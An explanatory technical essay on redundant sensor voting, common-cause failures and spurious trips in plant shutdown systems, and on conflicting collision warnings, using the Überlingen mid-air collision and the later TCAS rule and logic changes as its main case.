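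The probability that a transmitter has failed dangerously by time t after a test is about Dt, which averages DT/2 over the test interval T. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, explains T/2 as the expected time before the next test reveals the fault. A 1oo2 pair is out of action only if both transmitters have failed, which has probability (Dt)² and averages (DT)²/3. A 2oo2 pair is out of action if either transmitter has failed, so its PFD is twice that of a single transmitter. A 2oo3 group is out of action if both transmitters in any of its three possible pairs have failed, so its PFD is three times that of a 1oo2 pair.

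Spurious trips follow the opposite pattern. With 1oo2, either transmitter can cause a trip, so the rate is 2S. With 2oo2, the first failure occurs at a rate of 2S, and the other transmitter fails before technicians repair the first with probability SR, so the trip rate is 2S²R. With 2oo3, the first failure occurs at a rate of 3S, and one of the other two fails before the repair with probability 2SR, so the trip rate is 6S²R.

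The table uses 0.01 dangerous and 0.05 safe failures per transmitter per year, a yearly test and a 72-hour repair (0.0082 years).

| Rule | PFD formula | PFD | Spurious trip formula | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | DT/2 | 0.005 | S | 20 years |
| 1oo2 | (DT)²/3 | 0.000033 | 2S | 10 years |
| 2oo2 | DT | 0.01 | 2S²R | 24,000 years |
| 2oo3 | (DT)² | 0.0001 | 6S²R | 8,100 years |

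Adding a second transmitter under 1oo2 makes the function 150 times less likely to fail when needed, but doubles the spurious trips. Under 2oo2, the second transmitter almost eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of failing when needed. A third transmitter avoids this trade-off, because 2oo3 does far better than a single transmitter on both measures.

The reason is a symmetry that Lundteigen and Rausand describe in their lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. A function that needs M of its N transmitters working in order to act avoids a spurious trip only if at least N − M + 1 of them send no false signal. For 2oo3, both numbers are two, so the function can tolerate one failure of either kind. A 1oo2 pair tolerates one dangerous failure but no safe ones, while a 2oo2 pair tolerates one safe failure but no dangerous ones.

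Ye gives the general formulas, in which C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k transmitters out of N:

PFD = C(N, N − M + 1) × (DT)^(N − M + 1) / (N − M + 2)

Spurious trip rate = M × C(N, M) × S^M × R^(M − 1)

They hold only while DT and SR are small. The symmetry is easy to get wrong. According to Ye, a technical report from the International Society of Automation converted the 2oo4 rule incorrectly, and Saudi Aramco took its formulas from that report.

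Even with independent transmitters, the PFD of a 1oo2 pair is 0.000033, slightly worse than the 0.000025 given by multiplying two miss rates of 0.005. This is because technicians test both transmitters on the same day, so the probability that each has failed peaks at the same time, just before the next test. Testing them six months apart would lower the PFD to about 0.000021.

### One cause, several failures

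An interval of 8,100 years between spurious trips is not believable, because it holds only if nothing ever affects two transmitters at once. The transmitters are on the same vessel, in the same weather, and the same technician calibrates them. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several of them or makes them give wrong readings.

The usual way to include such failures is with the beta factor, β, the share of a transmitter's failures that affect all the redundant transmitters at once. The independent part of each formula then uses only the remaining share, 1 − β. The common-cause term added to it is βDT/2 for the PFD, and βS for the spurious trip rate of any rule that needs two or more votes. Ye's version leaves the spurious trip rate of 1oo2 at 2S and the PFD of 2oo2 at DT, because a single failure is enough to cause a false trip in 1oo2 or block a real one in 2oo2.

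With a β of 5% and the same inputs as before, the results are:

| Rule | PFD | Share of PFD from common cause | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.005 | – | 20 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00028 | 89% | 10 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.01 | – | 390 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00034 | 73% | 380 years |

Common-cause failures now account for most of the PFD of both 1oo2 and 2oo3, and for 96% of the spurious trips under 2oo3. At a β of just under 2%, they would account for half the PFD of 2oo3. Because 5% of dangerous failures disable every transmitter, adding transmitters can never make the function more than 20 times as reliable as it is with one.

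Common-cause failures strengthen the case for 2oo3, though. When failures were independent, its PFD was three times that of 1oo2. With common cause it is only about a fifth higher, and 2oo3 still has 38 times fewer spurious trips. This comparison slightly favors 2oo3, because the basic model uses the same β for two transmitters as for three. A cause that disables only two of three transmitters still defeats a 2oo3 vote, and three transmitters have three possible pairs instead of one. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a worked example for engineers, follows IEC 61508 in multiplying β by 1.5 for 2oo3. This correction raises the 2oo3 PFD in the table to about 0.00046. For spurious trips, the Norwegian PDS method uses a factor of 2.

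Lundteigen and Rausand add that dangerous and safe failures should have separate beta factors. A stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early, so data on the shared causes of one kind of failure are little use for estimating the other.

### Field data on shared failures

Engineers long took their beta factors from expert judgment and the nuclear industry. To measure them in oil and gas, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six facilities for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They went through the records with staff from each facility, whose knowledge partly made up for the lack of detail in many entries.

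The 917 pressure transmitters had 44 undetected dangerous failures in 32.3 million hours of operation, or 0.012 per transmitter per year, close to the 0.01 in the worked example. Thirteen of the 44 occurred in four common-cause events. In the first, five transmitters gave wrong readings because the measuring principle was unclear and the calibration was incorrect. In the second, someone had set the measuring range of three transmitters backwards. In the third, blocked tubing disabled three transmitters that were near each other. In the fourth, two transmitters read too low, and nobody found the reason.

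Thirteen out of 44 gives a β of 30%, and other ways of estimating β from the same events gave 21% and 19%. Hauge and colleagues chose 15% for all types of process transmitter, compared with 6% in the 2013 data handbook. At 15%, the PFD of the 2oo3 arrangement is 0.00082, only six times better than that of a single transmitter.

Four events are not many, and the beta factor may not suit them well. It assumes that a shared cause disables every transmitter in a voting group, but if the five badly calibrated transmitters were on different vessels, each vote could still have worked. However, Hauge and colleagues found that the facilities had not recorded many of their multiple failures as common-cause failures, even when the same fault recurred, so a review that relied on the plants' own classification would have found fewer. The beta factors for all the other equipment groups were also well above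 the handbook's. For shutdown valves, which had the most data, estimates ranged from 5% at one facility to 40% at another, so an average β is a poor guide to any particular plant.

Most of the known causes of the transmitter failures were setup or calibration mistakes, so a fourth transmitter would probably have been set up the same way. Having a different technician calibrate each transmitter, or testing them on different days, might help more than adding a fourth.

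There is less evidence on spurious trips. The 61508 Association's example uses failure rates from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that also carried out the field study. A pressure transmitter has 0.0044 safe failures a year, less than a tenth of the 0.05 assumed above, and a valve with its actuator and solenoid has 0.034. The example has two valves, either of which can stop the flow. If every safe failure of a valve closes it, the valves alone cause a spurious trip about every 15 years, while a single transmitter without voting would cause one about every 230 years, so voting among transmitters barely changes the total.

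The valves also account for most of the dangerous failures in that example. They contribute 81% of the whole function's PFD of 0.00129 (a risk reduction of 777 times), and the three voting transmitters contribute 18%. Multiplying β by 1.5 for the transmitters lowers the risk reduction to 717. Allowing for faults that the yearly test doesn't reveal lowers it to 295. The valve test, for instance, misses about 15% of the ways a valve can fail because it doesn't include a leak test. Those faults remain until somebody overhauls the valve.

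Some designers make a transmitter vote for a shutdown when it detects its own dangerous fault, which can add to the spurious trips caused by safe failures. At SINTEF's rates, this would multiply the transmitter's false votes by 2.6. Slow repairs can also add trips. The calculation assumes that the fault behind a false vote is repaired within 72 hours, but Hauge and colleagues found that detected dangerous faults often stayed unrepaired beyond the usual limit of about five days. If a false vote lasted two months in the worked example, independent failures would cause nearly as many spurious trips under 2oo3 as common-cause failures do.

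Some unnecessary trips happen without a broken part. Lundteigen and Rausand also count false demands, such as when a flame detector responds to sunlight or to a real flame from a welder's torch. Voting gives little protection against these if the light reaches every detector.

### Why a spurious trip is a hazard

After a spurious trip, operators have to restart the plant, and startups are dangerous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's digest of startup and shutdown accidents cites an industry estimate that incidents are five times more frequent during startup than in normal operation. The board also cites a 2010 study in which half of the incidents at refineries happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The first estimate is based on loss data published in 1992, and neither figure separates restarts after a spurious trip from planned startups after months of maintenance.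 An unplanned restart disturbs less equipment, but the crew has less time to prepare and probably wants to make up lost production. The Energy Institute (2022) describes a furnace that exploded when operators lit its burners during the restart after a trip.

Stopping and starting also strains equipment, and sometimes the shutdown itself can create the hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve on the outlet of a production separator that closes for no reason, which would block the flow much as the shut valve did at Milford Haven.

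Ye's first concern is that operators who have seen many spurious trips may lose trust in the shutdown function and bypass it, temporarily or permanently. As with Axelsson's intrusion detectors, the share of false alarms depends on how common the real event is. In the worked example, if the pressure reaches the limit once in ten years, a third of the trips from a single transmitter are spurious, as are half of those from a 1oo2 pair and about 2.5% of those from a 2oo3 group with a β of 5%. If the plant is well run and the pressure reaches the limit only once a century, the shares rise to 83%, 91% and 21%.

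Even a short bypass can cancel the benefit of voting. With a β of 5%, the 2oo3 group has a PFD of 0.00034. If operators bypass it for 41 hours a year, its average PFD rises to 0.005, the same as that of a single transmitter that is never bypassed.

Bypassed protection has contributed to several serious accidents. In May 2018, operators starting up a reactor at a Kuraray plastics plant in Texas disabled a safety interlock, an automatic protective action, while they looked for a problem that turned out to be a closed manual valve. According to CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), the startup continued with the interlock off, so the automatic actions to reduce the pressure did not happen when it reached its limit. The emergency relief system then released more than a ton of ethylene towards contractors, and the resulting fire injured 23 people. The investigators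 mainly blamed the relief pipe, which pointed sideways at an area where people worked, but the release would probably not have happened if the interlock had acted.

The previous year, a furnace tube ruptured at a refinery in the Netherlands after the flow through the furnace stopped and the burners kept firing. A low-flow trip should have shut off the gas. The refinery had a timer that let operators bypass the trip for five minutes. AIChE's *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) reports that operators thought this too short and routinely used older switches with no timer. Technical staff later concluded that five minutes had been enough. More than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid burned, and the unit was out of service for about a year. In 2008, a restart at Bayer's pesticide plant in West Virginia ended in an explosion that killed two workers. Operators had bypassed an interlock, as they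 had before, with managers' knowledge, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine.

These accidents show that people bypass shutdown functions and that doing so can be disastrous, but they don't establish that spurious trips are the usual reason. The Texas operators were troubleshooting, and the Dutch operators found the timer inconvenient. Ye's argument is plausible given how people respond to false alarms elsewhere, but a plant that eliminated spurious trips would still need to control its bypass switches. The Dutch refinery now requires a supervisor's key for bypass switches that have no timer.

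### Hundreds of functions

According to Hauge and colleagues, an oil and gas facility often has several hundred safety functions. Their spurious trip rates add up, just as false alarms do when any guard may fire. Suppose a facility has 300 functions with the transmitters from the worked example:

| Rule for every function | Spurious trips a year from transmitters |
|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 15 |
| 1oo2 | 30 |
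| 2oo3, β of 5% | 0.8 |

With one valve per function at SINTEF's rate, the valves would add about ten more trips a year, regardless of the transmitters. Many of these trips would stop only one pump or section of the plant, but some would spread, because a trip in one unit can create a real disturbance in the next and set off its shutdown function too. PTQ (2025), a refining journal, describes a steam plant whose unnecessary shutdown could have disrupted a whole refinery. The engineers there used a lower trip setting with a time delay, to give the control system time to recover from a less severe fault first. They checked in a simulation that the protection still acted in time.

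IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate for each function. A limit of one trip in ten years per function would allow 30 trips a year in a facility with 300 functions. To keep the whole facility to one spurious trip a year, each function could have one only every 300 years on average. In the worked example, the 2oo3 transmitters meet that limit, with one spurious trip in 380 years, but a single valve at SINTEF's rate does not, with one in about 29 years.

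### When layers count as independent

A vessel usually has several layers of protection, such as an alarm that prompts the operator to act, an automatic trip, and a relief valve that opens if the trip fails. Analysts multiply the layers' probabilities of failure, so if an alarm fails one time in ten and a trip has a PFD of 0.005, the probability that both fail is calculated as 0.0005.

Independent layers should share no sensor, logic solver or valve, and the event that starts the danger must not disable any layer. If the alarm and the trip read the same transmitter, a blocked tube disables both. Two layers that can each prevent the accident are in effect a 1oo2 arrangement, so the beta factor applies to them too. If two trips each have a PFD of 0.005 and share 5% of their failures, the combined PFD is about 0.00028, over ten times what multiplication gives. Norwegian regulations require "sufficient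 independence" between barriers, which leaves much to judgment. Separate trips may still have the same design, environment and maintenance crew.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* limits the risk reduction credited to an alarm to a factor of ten unless the company manages the alarm, including the operator's part, to the same standard as an automatic safety system. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, observes that the alarm limit is often so close to the trip limit that the operator has almost no time to respond. An analyst who counts such an alarm as a separate layer of protection credits the plant with protection it doesn't have.

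The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England followed the failure of two layers of protection that looked separate. Staff had long known that the tank's level gauge was faulty, which made the high-level alarm unreliable. The depot had also replaced the independent high-level trip with a new design, and nobody there realized that it would move to its test position unless it was locked correctly. The trip was in that position when the tank was about to overflow, so nothing warned the operator. The two devices had different technical faults, but Foord regards decisions by supervisors and managers as a possible common cause of failure in more than one layer. Managers who leave a known alarm fault unrepaired may well be careless about the trip too.

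Shared utilities are easier to find in advance, but Foord notes that few projects include a common-cause analysis. At the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia in 2009, each of the ten turbines had a trip designed to close its floodgate, but all the gates needed electrical power to close. The power failed, the gates stayed open and 75 people drowned.

Kuraray's 2015 hazard review listed three safeguards against high pressure in the reactor, but none was effective on the day of the fire. If each safeguard failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But an abnormal startup is when operators disable interlocks, control rooms fill with alarms (about 160 an hour that morning) and procedures no longer match what the plant is doing. Each safeguard's average failure rate, even if correct, would not have captured the effect of these conditions.

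### The same quantity, measured several times

Voting works because the transmitters all measure the same thing. If one of three pressure transmitters reads high and the other two don't, that one is probably wrong. The same reasoning fails if a vessel has one transmitter each for pressure, temperature and level. When the outlet is blocked and the vessel slowly fills, the level may be high while the pressure and temperature are still normal, so a two-out-of-three vote would overrule the correct warning.

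Designers therefore use voting only within a group that measures the same quantity, and let any group shut the plant down by itself.

Even within such a group, voting cannot correct a mistake in what the transmitters are supposed to detect. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, one high-level alarm was set below the normal startup level, so, as Foord points out, it could not detect an abnormal one. Voting among three level transmitters with that setting would not have helped, because all three would have given the same result.

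## The Überlingen collision and contradictory warnings

The pressure transmitters in a shutdown system can give conflicting signals about whether to close a valve, but closing it is the only action they can call for. Guards against mid-air collisions can also give conflicting instructions about which action to take. Two aircraft on a collision course will miss each other if one climbs and the other descends. Which one climbs usually matters little, as long as both crews follow the same plan.

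On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided near the town of Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with only its two pilots aboard. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on routes that crossed near Lake Constance. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft by radio and issues instructions to climb or descend if a collision is likely. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their TCAS then issued an instruction to climb, but they followed the controller and descended. The Boeing's crew also descended, following the instruction from their own TCAS.

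### The last minute

The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The report combines data from the flight and voice recorders, radar, radio and TCAS.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
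| 36 | Crew begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
| 34 | | Crew begins to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display about two and a half minutes before the collision and were trying to work out where it was. When TCAS commanded a climb, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed this out. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot at the controls then pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. At that point the controller repeated the order to descend, and two seconds later the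 pilot pushed the column forward again. The crew had evidently noticed the contradiction, and the second order may have persuaded them to keep descending.

The controller then told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but it was on their left. The instructor asked where it was, and the copilot told him. Eight seconds before the collision, when TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster, the copilot again said that it was telling them to climb.

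### The warnings on the ground

The controller should have separated the aircraft well before TCAS had to act. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes conditions in the Zurich control center, which managed that part of German airspace. One controller was covering all of Zurich's traffic while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. An unexpected late arrival at a nearby airport kept him moving between two radar screens ten feet apart.

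Zurich had its own guard, a short-term conflict alert that warns controllers when aircraft are about to come too close. Maintenance that night had disabled the visual version. A chart of the last minute in the BFU appendices shows that the audible version sounded 32 seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the conflict and given his first order, so he could not have learned anything new from the alert.

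A controller in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert on his screen and tried three times to telephone Zurich. Zurich's main telephone system was also down for planned work, and the backup had a programming error. The Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with Zurich before doing anything about aircraft in its area. The maintenance was therefore a common cause of two failures, since it removed both the warning on the Zurich controller's screen and the usual way for anyone else to warn him.

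### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, closing speed and height, and how soon it will be at its closest. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS announces traffic when that time falls below 48 seconds, and issues a command, called a "resolution advisory", at 35 seconds. The crew should not maneuver in response to the traffic announcement. They should follow the command at once, without asking the controller, by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

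If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages and select opposite directions. They keep tracking each other and can change a command if the aircraft are not separating fast enough. They can strengthen it to 2,500 feet a minute in the same direction, or reverse it from climb to descent or descent to climb.

TCAS coordination worked at Überlingen, giving the two crews opposite commands 36 seconds before the collision. TCAS assumes that pilots take five seconds to react and then pull up or push over gently. On that assumption, each aircraft had time to climb or descend about 740 feet. If both crews had followed their commands, the aircraft would have been about 1,470 feet apart vertically. If one had followed its command and the other had stayed level, they would have been about 740 feet apart. If one aircraft follows its command and the other moves the same way at the same rate,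 there is no vertical separation.

The TCAS units had no access to the controller's order, and he could learn of their commands only from the pilots. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS commanded it, by which time he had turned back to the other screen. The contradiction was also partly bad luck. The aircraft were at the same height, and the Tupolev's crew began to descend in the same second that TCAS commanded them to climb. If the units had assigned the descent to the Tupolev, the controller's order would have matched theirs.

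Once both aircraft were descending, TCAS strengthened its commands instead of reversing them. The Boeing's crew descended faster in response, while the Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller.

### Two crews with different rules

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to put the controller first. According to the FAA, their aircraft's flight manual called correctly following controllers' instructions "the most important tool" and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS when a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to obey TCAS. BFU found that the international rules and the manuals based on them were incomplete and "partially contradictory".

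Either rule would have prevented this collision if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet lower when their paths crossed. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have passed well above the Boeing. Even if the Tupolev's crew had done nothing, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below them by descending at the rate TCAS first commanded.

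The BFU listed the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS as immediate causes, and the poor integration of TCAS into aviation as a systemic one. The systemic cause seems more important for guard designers, because both crews were following the procedures they had learned, so more careful pilots with the same manuals could have made the same choices.

### Kuchar's scheme for overlapping systems

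Four years before the accident, James Kuchar, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, described this kind of conflict in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (1998). The paper considers what happens when two systems watch for the same hazard using different data or logic. Designers had usually kept such systems apart by having them warn different people. For example, a terrain alarm in the cockpit warned the pilots, while a separate one on the ground warned the controller. As designers added more automation, a single person increasingly received warnings from both systems.

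Kuchar's scheme has three ways for two systems to share detection and three ways to tell the operator what to do. Any of the first three can be combined with any of the second three, which gives nine possible arrangements.

| Function | Mode | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Simultaneous | Both systems watch the same hazard all the time | One fires while the other stays silent |
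| Detection | Inhibited | One system stays off while the other is responsible | A warning disappears at the handover |
| Detection | Partitioned | Each hazard belongs to one system | Alerts about different hazards call for conflicting actions |
| Resolution | Identical | Both systems give the same form of advice | The operator cannot tell which system fired |
| Resolution | Status plus command | One system describes the hazard, the other commands an action | The operator has another kind of output to learn |
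| Resolution | Independent | Each system works out its own command | The commands contradict each other |

Two terrain warning systems in the same cockpit are an example of simultaneous detection in which one system reports a status and the other gives a command. The older system senses that the aircraft is getting too close to the ground and commands the pilots to pull up. The newer one uses a terrain database and should warn them earlier, but it gives no command. If the database is wrong, the older system may go off first, and pilots who expect the reverse order may not fully trust the older system's warning.

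Kuchar's examples of inhibition and partitioning come from landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where ordinary TCAS would raise too many unnecessary alarms. A special system could replace TCAS during the approach, or it could track only the aircraft on the neighboring runway while TCAS tracked the rest. Partitioning would prevent the two systems from both issuing commands about the same aircraft, but one could still command a climb away from one aircraft while the other commanded a descent away from a second.

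At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew received two independently chosen commands about one hazard, and the rules did not make clear which to follow. Kuchar had warned that combining simultaneous detection with independent resolution could produce a climb command from one system and a descent command from the other, and that this arrangement needed some form of priority. The accident was an example of this arrangement, though an imperfect one, because one of the commands came from a person who had noticed the danger himself.

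Partitioning would have been impractical, since the controller and TCAS both have to watch every pair of aircraft in case the other fails. Under status plus command, the controller could have described the traffic but not ordered a climb or descent once TCAS had issued a command. To follow that rule, he would have had to know that TCAS had issued one. Inhibiting his authority altogether raises the same problem, because somebody has to tell him that TCAS has taken over.

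### Mapping where two systems disagree

Kuchar and his doctoral student Lixia Song later analyzed such conflicts mathematically and called them dissonance. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) represents the situation as a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as distance and closing speed. Each guard's threshold divides this space into a region where the guard fires and a region where it doesn't. If two guards have different boundaries, then in some situations only one fires, or the two call for different actions.

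The model separates two causes of dissonance. One is a difference of logic, where the guards apply different rules and would conflict even with perfect information. The other is sensor error, where at least one guard receives wrong information. Designers need to know which cause dominates, since better sensors will not remove a difference of logic.

For example, two guards with invented thresholds might watch an aircraft that has turned off a neighboring approach path. Guard A fires when the distance falls below 1,350 feet. Guard B fires when the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below 12 seconds. B therefore fires below a distance of 12 times the closing speed, which equals A's threshold only when the closing speed is 112.5 feet a second.

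| Closing speed (feet a second) | Guard A fires | Guard B fires | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | At 1,350 feet, 18 seconds before collision | At 900 feet, 12 seconds before | 6 seconds, A alone |
| 112.5 | At 1,350 feet, 12 seconds before | At 1,350 feet, 12 seconds before | None |
| 150 | At 1,350 feet, 9 seconds before | At 1,800 feet, 12 seconds before | 3 seconds, B alone |

The disagreements of six and three seconds in the table come entirely from logic and would occur even with a perfect sensor. If B's sensor overestimates the closing speed by 10%, then at 112.5 feet a second B will fire at 1,485 feet, 1.2 seconds before A. B will also fire 1.2 seconds early at the other two speeds, which shortens the disagreement in the first row and lengthens it in the last.

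Only some disagreements are dangerous. Suppose a pilot waits until both guards have fired, and an avoiding maneuver needs ten seconds to work. At 75 feet a second, the guards fire six seconds apart, but the second fires with 12 seconds left, so the pilot has enough time. At 150 feet a second, they fire only three seconds apart, but the second fires with nine seconds left, which is too late. With this strategy, any closing speed above 135 feet a second leads to a collision.

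In the doctoral thesis behind this work, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, Song calls such a region "dangerous dissonance space" and gives a way to find it. Designers can then shrink it by changing the thresholds or the operator's strategy, as Song and Kuchar propose in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation* (2003). In the example, raising A's threshold to 1,500 feet would give the pilot ten seconds at a closing speed of 150 feet a second, but would also cause more false alarms. Training the pilot to act as soon as either guard fires would give at least 12 seconds at every speed, but the pilot would then act on both guards' false alarms.

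At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS both detected that the aircraft were on a collision course but gave conflicting instructions about which should descend. The conflict came from a difference in logic. Each choice was reasonable by the method used to make it, and better radar would not have made them match. Only the controller's later mistake about the Boeing's position resembles sensor error.

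Song also applied the method to TCAS and a proposed system for managing conflicts between aircraft, to work out which maneuvers the new system could command without contradicting TCAS. This kind of check is much easier before anyone installs the second system.

### Pilots who did not follow the alerts

A pilot who uses a traffic display to judge the danger is in effect another alerting system with its own threshold. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, tested what happens when the pilot's judgment differs from the automatic system's.

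In their first experiment, 18 airline pilots, who averaged 15,200 flight hours, each flew 36 simulated approaches to a runway 4,300 feet from a parallel one. On every approach, an aircraft strayed towards them from the neighboring path. In two-thirds of the runs, a TCAS-type system told them when and how to avoid it. A pilot counted as following the command if the aircraft began a pull-up or push-over of at least a quarter g within five seconds, as TCAS assumes.

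The pilots did not follow the command in about 40% of those runs. Two-thirds of the pilots reacted within five seconds, but only 61% of these flew the commanded maneuver, so slow reactions were not the main reason. Many also turned, although TCAS commands only climbs and descents. Pilots who followed the commands had fewer near misses than pilots who received no commands and did something else. Even commands that the pilots did not follow exactly helped, presumably because the alert made them act.

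The pilots greatly preferred more detailed traffic displays that showed the neighboring approach path, but they followed fewer commands and had more near misses when using them. The extra information probably encouraged them to judge the danger by how far the other aircraft had strayed from its path, whereas TCAS also takes closing speed into account.

The second experiment supports this explanation. Nineteen people, most of them students with no flying experience, watched for straying aircraft without any automatic alerts. On average they reacted when the aircraft was 1,346 feet away. This distance was about the same for most collision paths, fast or slow, so they were using a rule like guard A's. The rule worked well when the other aircraft approached slowly, but in the hardest case, where the aircraft never joined its own approach path and flew straight at them at a steep angle, they reacted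 in time in only 4% of runs.

The third experiment used two automatic alerts that disagreed as in the worked example. One fired at 1,350 feet. The other estimated the risk of collision from the aircraft's movement, and fired at about 960 feet in a slow approach and 1,780 feet in a fast one. Twelve participants, none of them airline pilots, used displays that showed the threshold of one alert, the threshold of the other, or neither. Their reactions moved towards whichever threshold was displayed. Their reactions were furthest from the alert when the risk-based alert fired but the display showed the fixed distance, although the results varied too much to establish this trend.

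*Designing situation displays to promote conformance* (2001) likewise found that agreement between the display and the alert affected how well people detected collisions and how much they agreed with the alerts. Showing people the reason for an alert therefore seems to help, but in the third experiment people still often reacted late with every display.

These rates may not apply to cruising flight. An aircraft strayed on every run of the first experiment, so the pilots were expecting trouble. In 17% of approaches, they maneuvered before any alert. But Pritchett and Hansman cite a 1993 questionnaire about real TCAS commands, in which pilots said they had deliberately not followed 24.7% of them. If two crews independently disregarded commands at that rate, both would comply in only 57% of encounters. Ignoring many of these commands was probably harmless, since a pilot may have seen the other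 aircraft and known that it would stay clear.

Pritchett and Hansman also point out that pilots have few chances to learn to trust a system that gives commands so rarely. The 18 airline pilots had received an average of seven TCAS commands in their careers. A nurse may hear more alarms than that in an hour, so alarm fatigue is unlikely to explain why some pilots departed from the commands. They seem to have trusted their own reading of the display instead.

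### The priority rule and the revised logic

Shortly after the collision, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organization, issued a safety bulletin. According to FlightGlobal, it told pilots to follow a TCAS command even if a controller gave the opposite instruction. They should also follow it if they could see another aircraft and thought the command unnecessary, because that might not be the aircraft that triggered it. If TCAS commanded a climb when the aircraft was already near its maximum altitude, they should climb at least a little and never descend.

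There are good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller. Its information is more current than a controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly. The BFU added that TCAS issues a command only when other protection has failed, and that consulting the controller could use up the time left for the maneuver. TCAS also coordinates the maneuvers of both aircraft, which a controller who has overlooked the conflict may not be watching.

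A rule cannot guarantee that every crew will obey it, so engineers also changed what TCAS does when one crew doesn't. Version 7 had already introduced reversals coordinated between two TCAS aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7 Volume I* reports tests of that version in about two million simulated encounters. But according to Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar's *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, European analysts had reported that TCAS was limited in its ability to reverse a command in some encounters. To show what happens when a crew disobeys, simulations have to include pilots who disobey.

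Version 7.1 corrected the reversal logic. A diagram in *Separation Anxiety* (Rosenkrans, 2009) presents the new version as a solution to pilot error and shows the commands to the two aircraft swapping direction. In an encounter like the one at Überlingen, TCAS would command the Tupolev to keep descending and the Boeing to climb. This accommodates the crew that disobeyed but requires the other crew to abandon a maneuver they have just begun. A late reversal could therefore be dangerous if the first crew changed its mind at the same moment, and the logic Rosenkrans described allowed only one reversal.

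According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), the new version also dealt with a command to adjust vertical speed, to which some pilots responded in the wrong direction. Changing the logic took much longer than issuing the bulletin. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) dates the introduction of version 7.1 to 2010, eight years after the accident, when about 25,000 TCAS units were in service.

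Accident counts are little help in judging the rule or the new logic. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one per 100 million flight hours, so a change that halved the risk could take decades to show up. Compliance is a better measure, but the 24.7% figure predates the rule by about a decade. Flight recorder data would show how crews respond now, without relying on what pilots remember or are willing to admit.

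### What a fixed priority gives up

A fixed priority rule removes a decision that the Tupolev's crew had to make in a few seconds. It also lets each crew predict what the other will do, which matters more than choosing the best maneuver. Crews can only make that prediction if the rule is the same everywhere. If an airline gave its crews a slightly better rule of its own, they would be less safe when they met an aircraft that followed the standard one.

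The drawback of ranking the sources is that pilots have to ignore the lower-ranked one even when it is right. Pritchett and Hansman note that disregarding TCAS can be beneficial when pilots can see the other aircraft and know from the radio that it will stay on a safe path. Eurocontrol's rule requires them to maneuver anyway. The rule is sensible because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm and a mistaken sighting can be fatal, but it makes unnecessary commands more of a burden. Eurocontrol therefore also advised pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,000 feet a minute during the last 1,000 feet before their assigned height, since approaching it faster can trigger an unnecessary TCAS command.

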